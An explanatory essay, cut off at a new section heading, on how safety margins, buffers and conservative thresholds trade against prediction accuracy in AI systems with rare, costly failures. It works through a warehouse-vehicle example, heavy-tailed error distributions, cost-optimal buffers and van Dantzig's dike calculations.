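# Safety Margins and Better Prediction in AI Systems with Rare, Costly Failures

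## Safety margins and prediction in engineering and machine learning

A safety margin is room that a designer leaves for a prediction to be wrong. Builders make a beam stronger than the heaviest expected load requires, and toxicologists set the permitted dose of a food additive far below a dose that did no harm to animals. Many AI systems need similar room because they act on predictions, such as a car's estimate of where a pedestrian will step or a medical program's estimate of a patient's blood sugar. Where failures are rare and severe, developers can protect people by improving the prediction or widening the margin. Long before machine learning, engineers were arguing about how far one could replace the other.

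### A warehouse vehicle

For example, a driverless vehicle might carry pallets through a warehouse at 2 metres per second. A laser scanner and software estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. Together they are the vehicle's predictor, the part of an AI system that estimates a state of the world or the risk of an action. The vehicle travels 1 metre in the half second it takes to react and another 2 metres while braking at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 3 metres to stop. With a perfect predictor, it could drive on until an obstacle was exactly 3 metres away.

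A predictor's error is the estimated distance minus the true distance. A positive error is dangerous because the obstacle is nearer than the estimate. The error scale, *s*, is the typical size of the errors, say 10 centimetres. A miss is a dangerous case that the predictor treats as safe. For example, if a crate is 2.7 metres ahead but the estimate is 3.6 metres, the vehicle keeps going and hits it. A false alarm is a safe case that the predictor treats as dangerous, as when a reflection on a wet floor makes the vehicle brake in an empty aisle.

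Most errors will be about as large as *s*, but a few, in the tail of the error distribution, may be many times larger. In a heavy tail, the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, so a scanner that is usually accurate to within 10 centimetres may occasionally be wrong by 2 metres. Ordinary objects can cause such errors. The robot maker MiR warns in its *General safety precautions* that its robot cannot reliably detect glass or reflective walls, overhangs above the height of the scanner, pallets below it, or descending stairs. If the laser beam passes through a glass partition, the scanner may measure the distance to a wall several metres behind it.

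The vehicle's designer can leave room for error in three ways:

- A buffer is a fixed amount of distance, time, capacity or strength kept beyond what the prediction says is needed. With a buffer of 0.5 metres the vehicle brakes when the estimate falls to 3.5 metres, and it stops in time as long as the estimate is no more than 0.5 metres too long.
- A conservative threshold is a cut-off on a predicted risk, set so that the system stops, refuses or hands over to a person well before failure is likely. If the software also estimates the probability that a shape ahead is a person, the vehicle might stop at 1% instead of 50%.
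- Redundancy means several components doing the same job, so that one can fail without the system failing. A camera could work beside the scanner, with the vehicle stopping when either detects an obstacle. This helps only so far as the two do not fail together.

The warehouse can also set operating limits, the conditions in which the vehicle may run. MiR tells customers to keep ladders and scaffolds out of the robot's work area because the robot may drive into one while a person is standing on it.

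Commercial vehicles already work much like the imaginary one. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* describes a robot with "protective fields", predefined areas around it that grow as it drives faster. The robot stops when its scanners detect a person inside the active field, and waits until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. The German accident insurance body DGUV advises users of laser scanners to add the extra safety distances that manufacturers specify, because reflectivity, temperature and ageing can distort a reading. However, according to the trade article *How AGV protective fields influence productivity*, automated guided vehicles with smaller fields can drive faster, work closer together and stop less often for people nearby.

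### Safety factors and additive margins

Engineers usually express a reserve as a ratio called the safety factor, which is strength divided by load. A bridge that can carry 200 tonnes and never bears more than 100 has a safety factor of 2. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) normally requires a lower factor, 1.5, for transport aeroplanes, and the current online edition, the eCFR, has the same figure for transport helicopters. This factor multiplies the "limit load", the greatest load expected in service, so a part with a limit load of 40 kilonewtons must withstand 60.

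Toxicologists use much larger safety factors. In 1954, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing a dose harmless to animals by 100 to get an acceptable human intake, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*. Toxicologists now often explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, times another 10 for differences among people.

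The additive margin is strength minus load. For the bridge it is 200 − 100 = 100 tonnes. Like many engineers, Hansson uses "safety margin" only for this difference, and he gives the minimum distance between aircraft in flight as an example. The phrase also has the wider sense that covers factors, thresholds and redundancy.

The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when conditions change. At 1 metre per second, the warehouse vehicle needs only 1 metre to stop. A fixed buffer of 0.5 metres still covers a scanner error of 0.4 metres, but a factor of 1.2 on the stopping distance adds only 0.2 metres, which is too little. The extra distance caused by weak brakes, however, grows with speed. If a dusty floor cuts the braking from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels about 0.13 metres further at the lower speed and 0.5 metres further at the higher one. The factor covers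 both increases, but the fixed buffer only just covers the second and leaves nothing for scanner error.

### The dispute over probabilistic design

A single safety factor does not show how much strength and load vary. Suppose two bridges each have an average strength of 200 tonnes and an average load of 100, so both have a safety factor of 2. The difference between strength and load has a standard deviation of 20 tonnes for one bridge and 40 for the other. If that difference is normally distributed, the first bridge fails with a probability of about 3 in 10 million and the second with a probability of about 6 in 1,000, roughly 20,000 times as high. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) argues that because strength and load are both statistical variables, their quotient has a distribution, and a single value has no engineering meaning except to mark the distribution's centre.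 The paper proposes replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure.

Others object that safety factors are arbitrary. An engineer may calculate loads and stresses to 0.01% and then add a margin of 50–100%, and *A history of the safety factors* (2011) questions how much of this practice is science and how much is "black art". *Utilization of Factor of Safety in Geotechnical Solutions* reports that one design problem in soil and foundation work can yield a wide range of reasonable safety factors, and that the confusion leads to overconfidence and needless cost. Modern codes apply partial safety factors separately to loads and to strengths, but the engineers Thorburn and MacArthur think that too much emphasis on these factors "disguises the real risk of failure". In their view, the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction, and adjusting the factors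 mostly affects economy and how well a building serves its users.

Defenders reply that safety factors reflect more knowledge than is apparent. The civil engineer Galambos writes that they evolved from past successes and failures and from research on structures. Beal, another engineer, compares cutting them to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff, because nobody knows exactly where the edge is and thousands of buildings may go up to the new standard before anyone finds out. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) give the example of the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule combines reaction times, brake performance and the value of arriving soon into one number, which a driver can apply without taking attention off the road. They regard such rules as methods for reaching a decision, and allow that a fuller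 calculation might be the standard for judging whether the decision was right.

Much of this defence rests on a long record, and a newly trained neural network has no comparable one. A software update can also suddenly change the errors the network makes. The success of a factor of 2 in bridges is therefore no evidence that the same factor will suit the warehouse vehicle.

Hansson's own defence of safety factors starts from decision theory's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or known too imprecisely, and it does not depend on the record. On the standard account he cites, safety factors compensate for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Statistics can describe the variation in loads and materials, though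 poorly at the extremes. Test data on a material often cannot distinguish between plausible distributions (Hansson's example is gamma and lognormal), and two distributions that agree in the middle can differ enormously in the tail. The other three are mistakes in the theory or its use, and there is no good way to include them in the calculation.

Hansson illustrates this with a ship. A builder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable vessel, and the risk analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true chance is one in a hundred. The possibility of a mistake then raises the overall chance of sinking to about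 one in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure.

A probabilist can answer that this sum is itself a probability calculation, which the analyst should have done in the first place. The disagreement is about whether "one in a thousand" and "one in a hundred" mean anything here. Hansson doubts that a calculation can accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, grants that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, but observes that engineers in practice still add other protections, such as designing for robustness. Hansson's argument gives a reason to keep some reserve against the unknown but no way to decide how much, and reserves use resources. His encyclopedia entry compares this to trees, which survive storms if they have thick stems but may then lose the competition for light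 to taller, more slender ones.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Building codes already combine the two. In the method that Clausen and Cantwell describe, an engineer typically uses statistics to find a high load (the 95th percentile, for instance) and a low strength (the 5th), then multiplies the load by one factor from the code and divides the strength by another. A purely probabilistic code would still depend on convention. According to *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*,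 two roughly equally justifiable probabilistic codes can require assumed costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Safety reserves in machine learning

This dispute entered machine learning through a classification of safety principles. Möller and Hansson's *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) sorted 24 principles into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Safety reserves include both safety factors and additive margins. Kush Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) looked for a counterpart of each category in machine learning.

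Training usually minimises a model's average loss over a set of examples. Varshney defines the risk of a model *h*, written *R*(*h*), as its expected loss over all the cases it could be given. This expectation accounts for known probabilities but not for uncertainty in Hansson's sense. The training examples may come from conditions unlike those in which people use the model, or include almost nothing from some rare region. A model that doctors use on only a handful of patients may also do much worse than its long-run average. Varshney thinks these problems matter little for choosing news stories for a web page, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, but matter a great deal for medical diagnosis or prison sentencing.

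To build in a reserve, he writes the unknown conditions as θ. For each θ there is a best attainable risk, *R*\*(θ), which is the risk of the model one would choose if one knew θ. The designer then looks for the model *h* that keeps one of two quantities small in the worst case:

- the greatest ratio, max over θ of *R*(*h*, θ) / *R*\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor
- the greatest difference, max over θ of [*R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ)], which corresponds to an additive margin

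An invented example for the warehouse shows how much the choice matters. The air is clean on 95% of trips and dusty on 5%. Risk is the expected damage in euros per thousand trips, and the lowest attainable risk is 1 in clean air and 10 in dust.

| Model | Risk in clean air | Risk in dust | Average risk | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 11 | 3.40 | 3.0 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 14 | 2.13 | 1.5 | 4 |
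| C | 1 | 20 | 1.95 | 2.0 | 10 |

Ordinary training would favour C, which has the lowest average. The ratio favours B and the difference favours A.

In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) apply the same formulas to machines that act in the physical world, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, which have too many possible outcomes to list. They also describe a fairness rule as a kind of safety factor because it limits the expected harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the harm to everyone else.

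Varshney's reserve is only loosely analogous to a bridge's. A bridge's reserve is the gap between its load and the load that would make it collapse, whereas Varshney's compares a model with the best model anyone could have had. If no scanner on the market works in dust, a model can score a perfect ratio of 1 and the vehicle can still hit people. Varshney's reserve also covers only the conditions that the designer thought to include in θ. In practice, it helps designers choose a predictor that holds up better in bad conditions, but the vehicle would still need its half-metre margin.

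*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses "safety margin" in another sense, to mean the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance in the open world. A detector that is right 99% of the time in training and 95% on the road has a margin of four percentage points. Developers want this margin to be small, whereas bridge engineers want a large safety margin.

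### What "substitute" can mean

The claim that a margin can substitute for accuracy can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a margin can achieve the same failure rate as a better predictor. A vehicle with a cheap scanner and a long buffer might hit things as seldom as one with a good scanner and a short buffer. How long the buffer must be depends on *s* and on the tail. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the margin to calculate how much prediction error a controller can tolerate while it learns to keep a machine within safe states. The paper starts from a controller that is already safe and divides its smallest margin by an upper bound on how much each unit of prediction error can reduce that margin. With a margin of 0.5 metres and a bound of 2, the learned controller could tolerate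 errors of up to 0.25 metres. The theorem does not guarantee safety for larger errors.

A second claim is that the margin achieves that failure rate at lower cost than better prediction. Two equally safe vehicles can still differ in how many pallets they move in a day, because a buffer adds a little time to every trip. Much of the cost of a better predictor comes once, in development, so a busy fleet has more reason to pay for accuracy than a single vehicle on a quiet site. Sometimes one purchase improves both the prediction and the margin. According to the trade article on protective fields, a more reliable scanner needs fewer repeated scans before it responds, which shortens the stopping distance and therefore the protective field.

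*SafeWall* (2026), a system that recommends time limits for jobs on large shared computers, adds a buffer to the output of any predictor. An operator can set the buffer with a single number, such as the share of jobs whose running time the system may underestimate. The system calculates the size of the buffer from the predictor's past errors, and better predictions still improve the result. Recent designs like this one therefore don't establish the boldest claim about margins, that they protect people whatever the quality of the predictor.

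A theorem in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a safety margin depends on prediction error. In the paper, a program for managing diabetes has a shield that blocks any action predicted to bring blood glucose too low. Suppose the danger line is 70 milligrams per decilitre, and the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 15 in at most 1% of cases. If the shield blocks every action with a predicted low below 85, a permitted action keeps the patient at or above 70 with a probability of at least 99%. This guarantee depends on both the predictor's 15-point error bound and the 1% rate at which it exceeds that bound. If the predictor does worse on a new group of patients, a cutoff of 85 no longer guarantees the 99% probability.

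The warehouse vehicle has the same problem when the owner puts up a glass partition. Its past distance errors were all a few tens of centimetres and its buffer is half a metre, but the new error is 5 metres. A speed limit low enough that a collision hurts nobody would still work, and so would a rule against glass in the aisles, because neither depends on the estimated distance.

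## How a margin trades against accuracy

The half-metre buffer fails at the glass partition because the designer sized it from the scanner's past errors, assuming that later errors would be no larger. Anyone who uses a long buffer in place of a good scanner relies on several such assumptions.

### Five premises of substitution

The case for letting a margin replace accuracy needs all of the following premises:

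- The designer knows the tail of the errors well enough to size the margin. A thousand ordinary trips may show the typical error and nothing about glass.
- There is a direction in which caution is safe. A warehouse vehicle can nearly always stop. A diabetes program has less freedom, because withholding insulin prevents low blood glucose but eventually makes glucose dangerously high.
- Caution costs less than accuracy. The time that the buffer takes must cost less than the better scanner would.
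- Layers of protection fail separately. If a scanner and a camera each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If dust causes all the misses, both may fail together nearly one time in 1,000.
- Nobody and nothing responds to the margin by using it up. Workers who notice that the vehicle always stops in time may start stepping in front of it, and a manager may decide that it can safely go faster.

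A short calculation can test the premises about the tail and the cost. It assumes that there is only one vehicle, that it has one scanner and can always stop safely, and that the workers around it behave as they did before the buffer was added.

### The exchange rate between buffer and error

Let *b* be the buffer and *s* the error scale, and let *S*(*x*) be the probability that an error in the dangerous direction is more than *x* times *s*. The vehicle hits an obstacle when the error exceeds the buffer, so

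probability of failure = *S*(*b*/*s*).

If the buffer is 50 centimetres and the error scale is 10 centimetres, the ratio *b*/*s* is 5. Doubling the buffer to 100 centimetres or halving the error scale to 5 centimetres raises the ratio to 10. Both changes therefore give the same failure probability, whatever the shape of *S*.

This exchange rate holds only if the better scanner shrinks every error in the same proportion, including the largest, which training does not always achieve. It also assumes that the errors centre on zero. Suppose they follow a normal distribution, but the scanner reads 30 centimetres too long on average. Only 20 centimetres of the buffer remain for random error, and the vehicle fails on about 2.3% of approaches. Halving the random error cuts this to about 3 in 100,000, but doubling the buffer cuts it to about 1 in a trillion. The buffer has to cover both the bias and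 the random error, and a more precise scanner with the same bias reduces only the random error.

Few learned predictors have a hard upper limit on their errors. When one does, the designer does not need *S*, because a margin of at least that limit times the system's sensitivity to error is enough. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) proves this rule for a scheduling problem.

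Developers usually report average error, which can be a poor guide to the errors that matter. *Risk-Aware Safe Throughput Forecasting for Starlink Networks* (2026) forecasts how much data a satellite internet link will carry, where the dangerous mistake is an overestimate. Raising the permitted share of overestimates from 30% to 50% generally reduced the average error but made the overestimates more severe. A developer who chose a setting by average error alone would tend to pick one with more severe overestimates.

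Tests of *SafeWall*, a system that recommends time limits for computer jobs, compared several buffers on a log of jobs from a large computer. A fixed buffer left 7.1% of jobs with too little time, and the recommended limits were off by 78 seconds on average. A percentage buffer left only 1.1% short, but the average discrepancy rose sevenfold, to 547 seconds. A failure rate of 1% is easy to measure in a long log, but systems with very costly failures need rates thousands of times lower. At those rates, the buffer they need depends on the shape of the tail.

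### Thin and heavy tails

The table shows the buffer that each of three tails requires, measured in error scales. The Pareto distribution, which insurers use for large losses, has a heavy tail. *Pareto models for risk management* (Charpentier and Flachaire, 2019) gives its formula. With an exponent of 2, the probability that an error exceeds *x* times the scale is 1/*x*², so an error ten times as large is a hundred times as rare.

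| Tail | *S*(*x*) | Buffer for 1 failure in 1,000 | Buffer for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | area under the bell curve beyond *x* | 3.09 | 4.75 |
| Exponential | e^(−*x*) | 6.91 | 13.8 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1/*x*² | 31.6 | 1,000 |

The warehouse scanner has an error scale of 10 centimetres. To keep failures to 1 in a million approaches, it needs a buffer of 48 centimetres if its errors have a normal tail and 100 metres if they have a Pareto tail. The existing half-metre buffer would fail about once in 3.5 million approaches with a normal tail, once in 150 with an exponential tail and once in 25 with a Pareto tail.

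The scale is the standard deviation for the normal distribution, the mean for the exponential and the smallest possible error for the Pareto, so it is fairer to compare the growth between the two columns than the entries themselves. Making failures a thousand times rarer takes 1.54 times as much buffer with a normal tail, twice as much with an exponential tail and almost 32 times as much with the Pareto tail.

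A heavy tail also limits the benefit of better prediction. If a buffer allows one failure in 1,000, halving the error scale cuts the failure rate to about 3 in 10 billion with a normal tail and 1 in a million with an exponential tail, but only to 1 in 4,000 with the Pareto tail. Because a heavy tail weakens larger buffers and better prediction equally, it isn't by itself a reason to prefer either one.

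Ordinary data may not show what kind of tail a predictor's errors have. Charpentier and Flachaire warn that real distributions often follow a Pareto curve only very far out, perhaps beyond the 99.9th percentile. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) reports that in satellite navigation, a normal curve may describe most position errors well, but errors beyond two or three standard deviations are more frequent than it predicts. Engineers who keep the normal curve for safety calculations therefore enlarge its standard deviation, which amounts to adding a buffer.

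Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, study three distributions that have the same mean and the same standard deviation but different tails. Their subject is a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Unsold stock wastes money and unmet demand loses profit, so the stock above average demand is a buffer. The prices determine how often the seller should be willing to run out. With a mean and a standard deviation of 50 units each, the cheapest orders are as follows:

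| What the seller knows about demand | Order if prices justify running out 1 time in 1,000 | Order if they justify 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 345 | 691 |
| Lognormal | 463 | 1,850 |
| Pareto, exponent 2.41 | 512 | 8,950 |
| Only the mean and standard deviation | 839 | 25,050 |

The Pareto order is about 1.5 times as large as the exponential one at 1 in 1,000, and 13 times as large at 1 in a million. The last row uses Herbert Scarf's 1958 rule for a seller who knows only the mean and standard deviation and wants to minimize the worst-case expected cost. Das and colleagues show that Scarf's order is also the best one for a particular distribution with a power-law tail of exponent 2, so in effect a seller who knows the spread but not the tail should order as if the tail were heavy.

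For any distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by *k* standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + *k*²), and some distributions reach that limit. A designer who knows only the mean and standard deviation therefore needs a buffer of about 31.6 standard deviations to guarantee at most one failure in 1,000, and about 1,000 standard deviations to guarantee at most one in a million. These are the same multiples as for the Pareto tail.

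Finance has long used a cruder correction. Charpentier and Flachaire describe how practitioners used a normal curve to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time, then multiplied that estimate by 3. If the normal curve is right, the result is about 7 standard deviations, and losses exceed it roughly 1.5 times in a trillion. If only the mean and standard deviation are right, losses could exceed it up to 2% of the time, twice the original target. The factor of 3 could be far too large or too small, and the standard deviation isn't enough to tell which.

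Das and colleagues quote critics of Scarf's rule who consider its worst cases unrealistic and fear that it does badly in likelier ones. To answer this objection, the researchers mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into the exponential and lognormal distributions. When the seller had to keep stockouts rare, even a small admixture made the robust order cheaper than the order designed for the original distribution. The test somewhat favours the robust rule, because the added demand followed the distribution for which that rule is best. It still shows that a little heavy-tailed demand can make a buffer sized for a thin tail a poor choice.

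### The cheapest buffer

Safety targets such as 1 in a million are often conventions. A designer can instead choose the buffer that costs least overall. Let *c* be the cost of one more unit of buffer on each approach to an obstacle, and *L* the loss from a collision. The expected cost of an approach is

*cb* + *L*·*S*(*b*/*s*).

A longer buffer raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where another unit of buffer costs exactly as much as it saves in expected collisions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

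- for the exponential tail, *c* = (*L*/*s*)·e^(−*b*/*s*), so *b* = *s*·ln(*L*/(*cs*))
- for the Pareto tail with exponent 2, *c* = 2*Ls*²/*b*³, so *b* = (2*Ls*²/*c*)^(1/3).

In the warehouse, let one unit be 10 centimetres, so *s* = 1. Suppose each unit of buffer costs 1 cent per approach in lost time and a collision costs €10,000, so *L*/*c* is one million. The table also shows the results with a better scanner that halves the error scale.

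| | Exponential tail | Pareto tail, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest buffer, *s* = 1 | 13.8 units | 126 units |
| Remaining failure probability | 1 in a million | 6.3 in 100,000 |
| Total cost per approach | 14.8 cents | 189 cents |
| Cheapest buffer, *s* = 0.5 | 7.3 units | 79 units |
| Remaining failure probability | 0.5 in a million | 4.0 in 100,000 |
| Total cost per approach | 7.8 cents | 119 cents |

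With the exponential tail, the vehicle keeps a buffer of 1.38 metres, and almost all the cost is lost time. With the Pareto tail, it keeps a buffer of 12.6 metres, which would make it useless in many aisles. It also fails 63 times as often, and expected collisions account for a third of the cost. The designer accepts the higher failure rate because a larger buffer would reduce it so little.

Halving the error saves 48% of the cost with the exponential tail and 37% with the Pareto tail, but the Pareto tail gives the larger saving in money, about 70 cents per approach compared with 7. For a vehicle that makes 1,000 approaches a day, a scanner that costs an extra €20,000 would pay for itself in about nine months with the exponential tail and in one month with the Pareto tail. Whether a wider margin is cheaper than better prediction therefore depends partly on the tail, which the designer may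 not know.

The table also shows that an owner who minimises cost will use most of the improvement in accuracy to gain speed rather than safety, even if no worker or manager is careless. If the designer kept the 13.8-unit buffer after halving the error, failures under the exponential tail would fall from 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion. But the buffer that minimises cost is 7.3 units, and with it the failure rate only halves.

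In a real system, the performance lost to caution may vary from moment to moment. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests a module that corrects a self-driving system's learned estimates, including the distance to the vehicle in front. It measures the loss as the extra time needed to finish a track, compared with a system that has perfect perception. Most of the time the corrected system steered much as the perfect one did. On one stretch, where the track curved slightly more, the module estimated a large uncertainty and the steering changed sharply. A margin that grows only in such places can reduce performance less than a constant one, provided that the system detects when its estimates are uncertain.

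### How far failures overshoot

So far every collision has counted as equally harmful, but an error that only just exceeds the buffer may do less harm than one that greatly exceeds it. With an exponential tail, the average overshoot is one error scale, however long the buffer. With a Pareto tail, Charpentier and Flachaire's formula gives an average overshoot of the buffer divided by one less than the exponent, which equals the buffer when the exponent is 2. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) describes how analysts plot the average overshoot against the threshold to judge whether a Pareto-type tail fits their data.

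In the warehouse, the average exponential failure exceeds the buffer by 10 centimetres. The vehicle has nearly finished braking when it hits the obstacle, at about 0.45 metres per second. The average Pareto failure exceeds its 12.6-metre buffer by another 12.6 metres. If a failure exceeds the buffer by more than 2 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle before it starts to brake, at its full speed of 2 metres per second. This would happen in about three-quarters of the Pareto failures.

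A vehicle's top speed limits the harm it can do, but a program that trades securities may have no such limit, and its loss can grow in proportion to the overshoot. If each unit of overshoot costs a million times as much as a unit of buffer, the best buffer under an exponential distribution stays at 13.8 units, with a total cost of 14.8. Under a Pareto distribution, the buffer that minimizes total cost rises from 126 units to 1,000, and the total cost rises from 189 to 2,000, half of it buffer and half expected loss. Das and colleagues prove that Scarf's rule approaches the same even split when the acceptable chance of running out approaches zero.

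### The Dutch dikes

The calculation of the cheapest buffer comes from flood protection. On 1 February 1953, a storm broke through dikes in the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician van Dantzig (1956) looked for the dike height that minimised the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods. He assumed that each extra metre costs the same, that water above the dike destroys everything behind it, and that the distribution of flood heights has an exponential tail. Under these assumptions, the formula for the best height contains the same logarithm as in the warehouse example.

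When the tail is thin, the best margin grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so people who disagree about the value of a life can still agree on a margin. Van Dantzig could find no scientific way to value human lives and suggested that the authorities multiply the value of the goods by a factor of their choosing. On his cautious estimate of the tail, a factor of 2 adds only about 27 centimetres to the dike. When he set every doubtful constant to its least favourable value, the height came to 6.73 metres, compared with the 6 metres he thought reasonable. In the warehouse, doubling the cost of a collision lengthens the cheapest buffer by 7 centimetres with the thin exponential tail and by 3.3 metres with the heavy Pareto tail.

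Van Dantzig knew that his exponential tail was doubtful. The highest floods tended to lie above the line that fitted the others, and he suspected that they came from "storms of a type different from the ordinary ones". When his colleagues analysed one group of storms that had followed similar paths, they found that the probability of a flood halved with every 25 centimetres of water level, rather than every 21. He kept the exponential form because he had no reliable records from before 1888.

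In *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections*, Oddo, Lee and colleagues (2017) reran his model with later data. Their version of his original calculation gave a recommended dike increase of 2.35 metres. Allowing for uncertainty in the constants added 5 centimetres, and a better model of sea-level rise brought the figure to 2.6 metres. They then replaced the exponential tail with one whose shape they estimated from 137 years of tide records, which raised the figure to 4.5 metres.

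Their best estimate of the tail was milder than the old one, putting the once-in-10,000-years flood at 6.78 metres, compared with about 8 metres on van Dantzig's line. The recommendation still rose because the new estimate was very uncertain, and the possible tails with extreme surges caused most of the variation in expected damage. The parameter that sets the tail's shape was the largest source of uncertainty in total costs, damage and flood probability. Oddo and colleagues also found that a dike designed for 1-in-10,000-year protection might well provide less than 1-in-100-year protection. They offer the model as a teaching example, with simplified building costs, so the exact heights are not a guide for engineers. But the higher recommendation suggests that a margin based only on the best estimate of the tail may be too small.

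Economists have also criticised van Dantzig's solution because it aims for the same flood probability after each investment. In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam calls it "both incomplete and wrong" when the economy is growing. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* derives a periodic schedule of investments instead. Similarly, *c* and *L* change when a warehouse becomes busier or starts to admit visitors, so the owner has to recalculate the buffer.

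### The floor set by unfamiliar scenes

Van Dantzig's unusual storms suggest a harder case, in which the rare errors do not belong to the same distribution as the common ones. Suppose that on one approach in 10,000 the scene is of a kind that the predictor has never met, such as a mirrored wall, and that the error then exceeds 50 metres. On all other approaches the errors have the exponential tail. For any buffer of up to 50 metres,

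probability of failure = 1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000)·*S*(*b*/*s*).

With the 1.38-metre buffer, the total failure rate is 1.01 in 10,000, of which familiar scenes contribute about 1 in a million. Either doubling the buffer or halving the error on familiar scenes reduces that contribution to about 1 in a trillion. Either change removes only 1% of the total risk, and neither can lower the remaining 1 in 10,000.

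The costs lead to the same conclusion. At €10,000 per collision, the unfamiliar scenes add €1 to the expected cost of every approach, raising it from about 15 cents to €1.15. Halving the error on familiar scenes still saves 7 cents. A buffer longer than 50 metres would cost more than €5 per approach to save at most €1, and some errors might still exceed it. The cheapest buffer therefore stays at 1.38 metres. If collisions cost enough to justify the longer buffer, the vehicle would need more than 53 metres of clear aisle ahead and would hardly ever move.

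Testing on familiar scenes can hide the floor. A developer will measure 1 failure in a million, and each new version of the predictor may improve on that figure while the true risk remains about a hundred times higher. The 1 in 10,000 is also an invented number, because nobody can count the kinds of scene that a predictor has yet to meet. Doorn and Hansson give such dangers as the reason for keeping safety factors, but a fixed buffer protects against them only when the resulting error is smaller than the buffer.

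Safety arguments have a similar floor, as in the sum for the ship with the billion-to-one chance of sinking. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give its general form, where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound:

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)·*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)·*P*(not *A*).

Error rates in other fields suggest realistic values for the chance that an argument is flawed. One statistical analysis of biomedical research estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest dose errors in 1–2% of administrations, even though lives depend on the calculations. These are loose analogies for an engineer's safety case, but they make it hard to believe a failure probability near one in a billion that rests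 on a single argument.

One objection is that a flaw could equally mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the exercise is hopeless because some chance of a flaw always remains. They answer that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that both are wrong. The benefit depends on how independent the two arguments are, as it does for a scanner and a camera.

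In the warehouse, a designer can lower the floor by making unfamiliar scenes rarer, making collisions less harmful or having the vehicle stop when it does not recognise what it sees. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the last approach in a simulated driving task. A short route crossed three hazardous squares and ended in a crash on about 27% of drives, while a longer route was safe. The short route still had the better average result, so a program that maximised the average always took it.

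A more cautious program rated each route by its worst outcomes, but it took its crash probabilities directly from the recorded data. As long as the data contained no crash, it estimated the probability as zero and drove into the hazard. If the three squares were equally dangerous, each would cause a crash about 10% of the time, and five visits to one square would pass without a crash 59% of the time. The program that Löhr and colleagues propose allows for every crash probability reasonably compatible with the data. With few observations that range is wide, so the program took the detour and never crashed. The task was small and always offered a safe detour, so the result depends on a safe option being available.

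Recognising an unfamiliar scene is also harder with photographs than on a grid. Löhr and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object, then tested how well their method could distinguish familiar images from those in other collections. Given one of each, it rated the unfamiliar image as more uncertain about 98% of the time when that image showed a house number, but only 93% of the time when it came from a collection of similar everyday objects. The method did better than the six others they compared. If such a detector caught nine in ten unfamiliar scenes, the lowest failure rate the warehouse vehicle could reach would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, still ten times the rate on familiar scenes. The vehicle would also stop for some scenes it could have handled.

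## Fixed buffers

Stopping a vehicle in an unfamiliar scene helps only if stopping is safe. Buffers are most dependable when it is safe to err in one direction and the size of the error has a firm upper limit.

### Bounded errors

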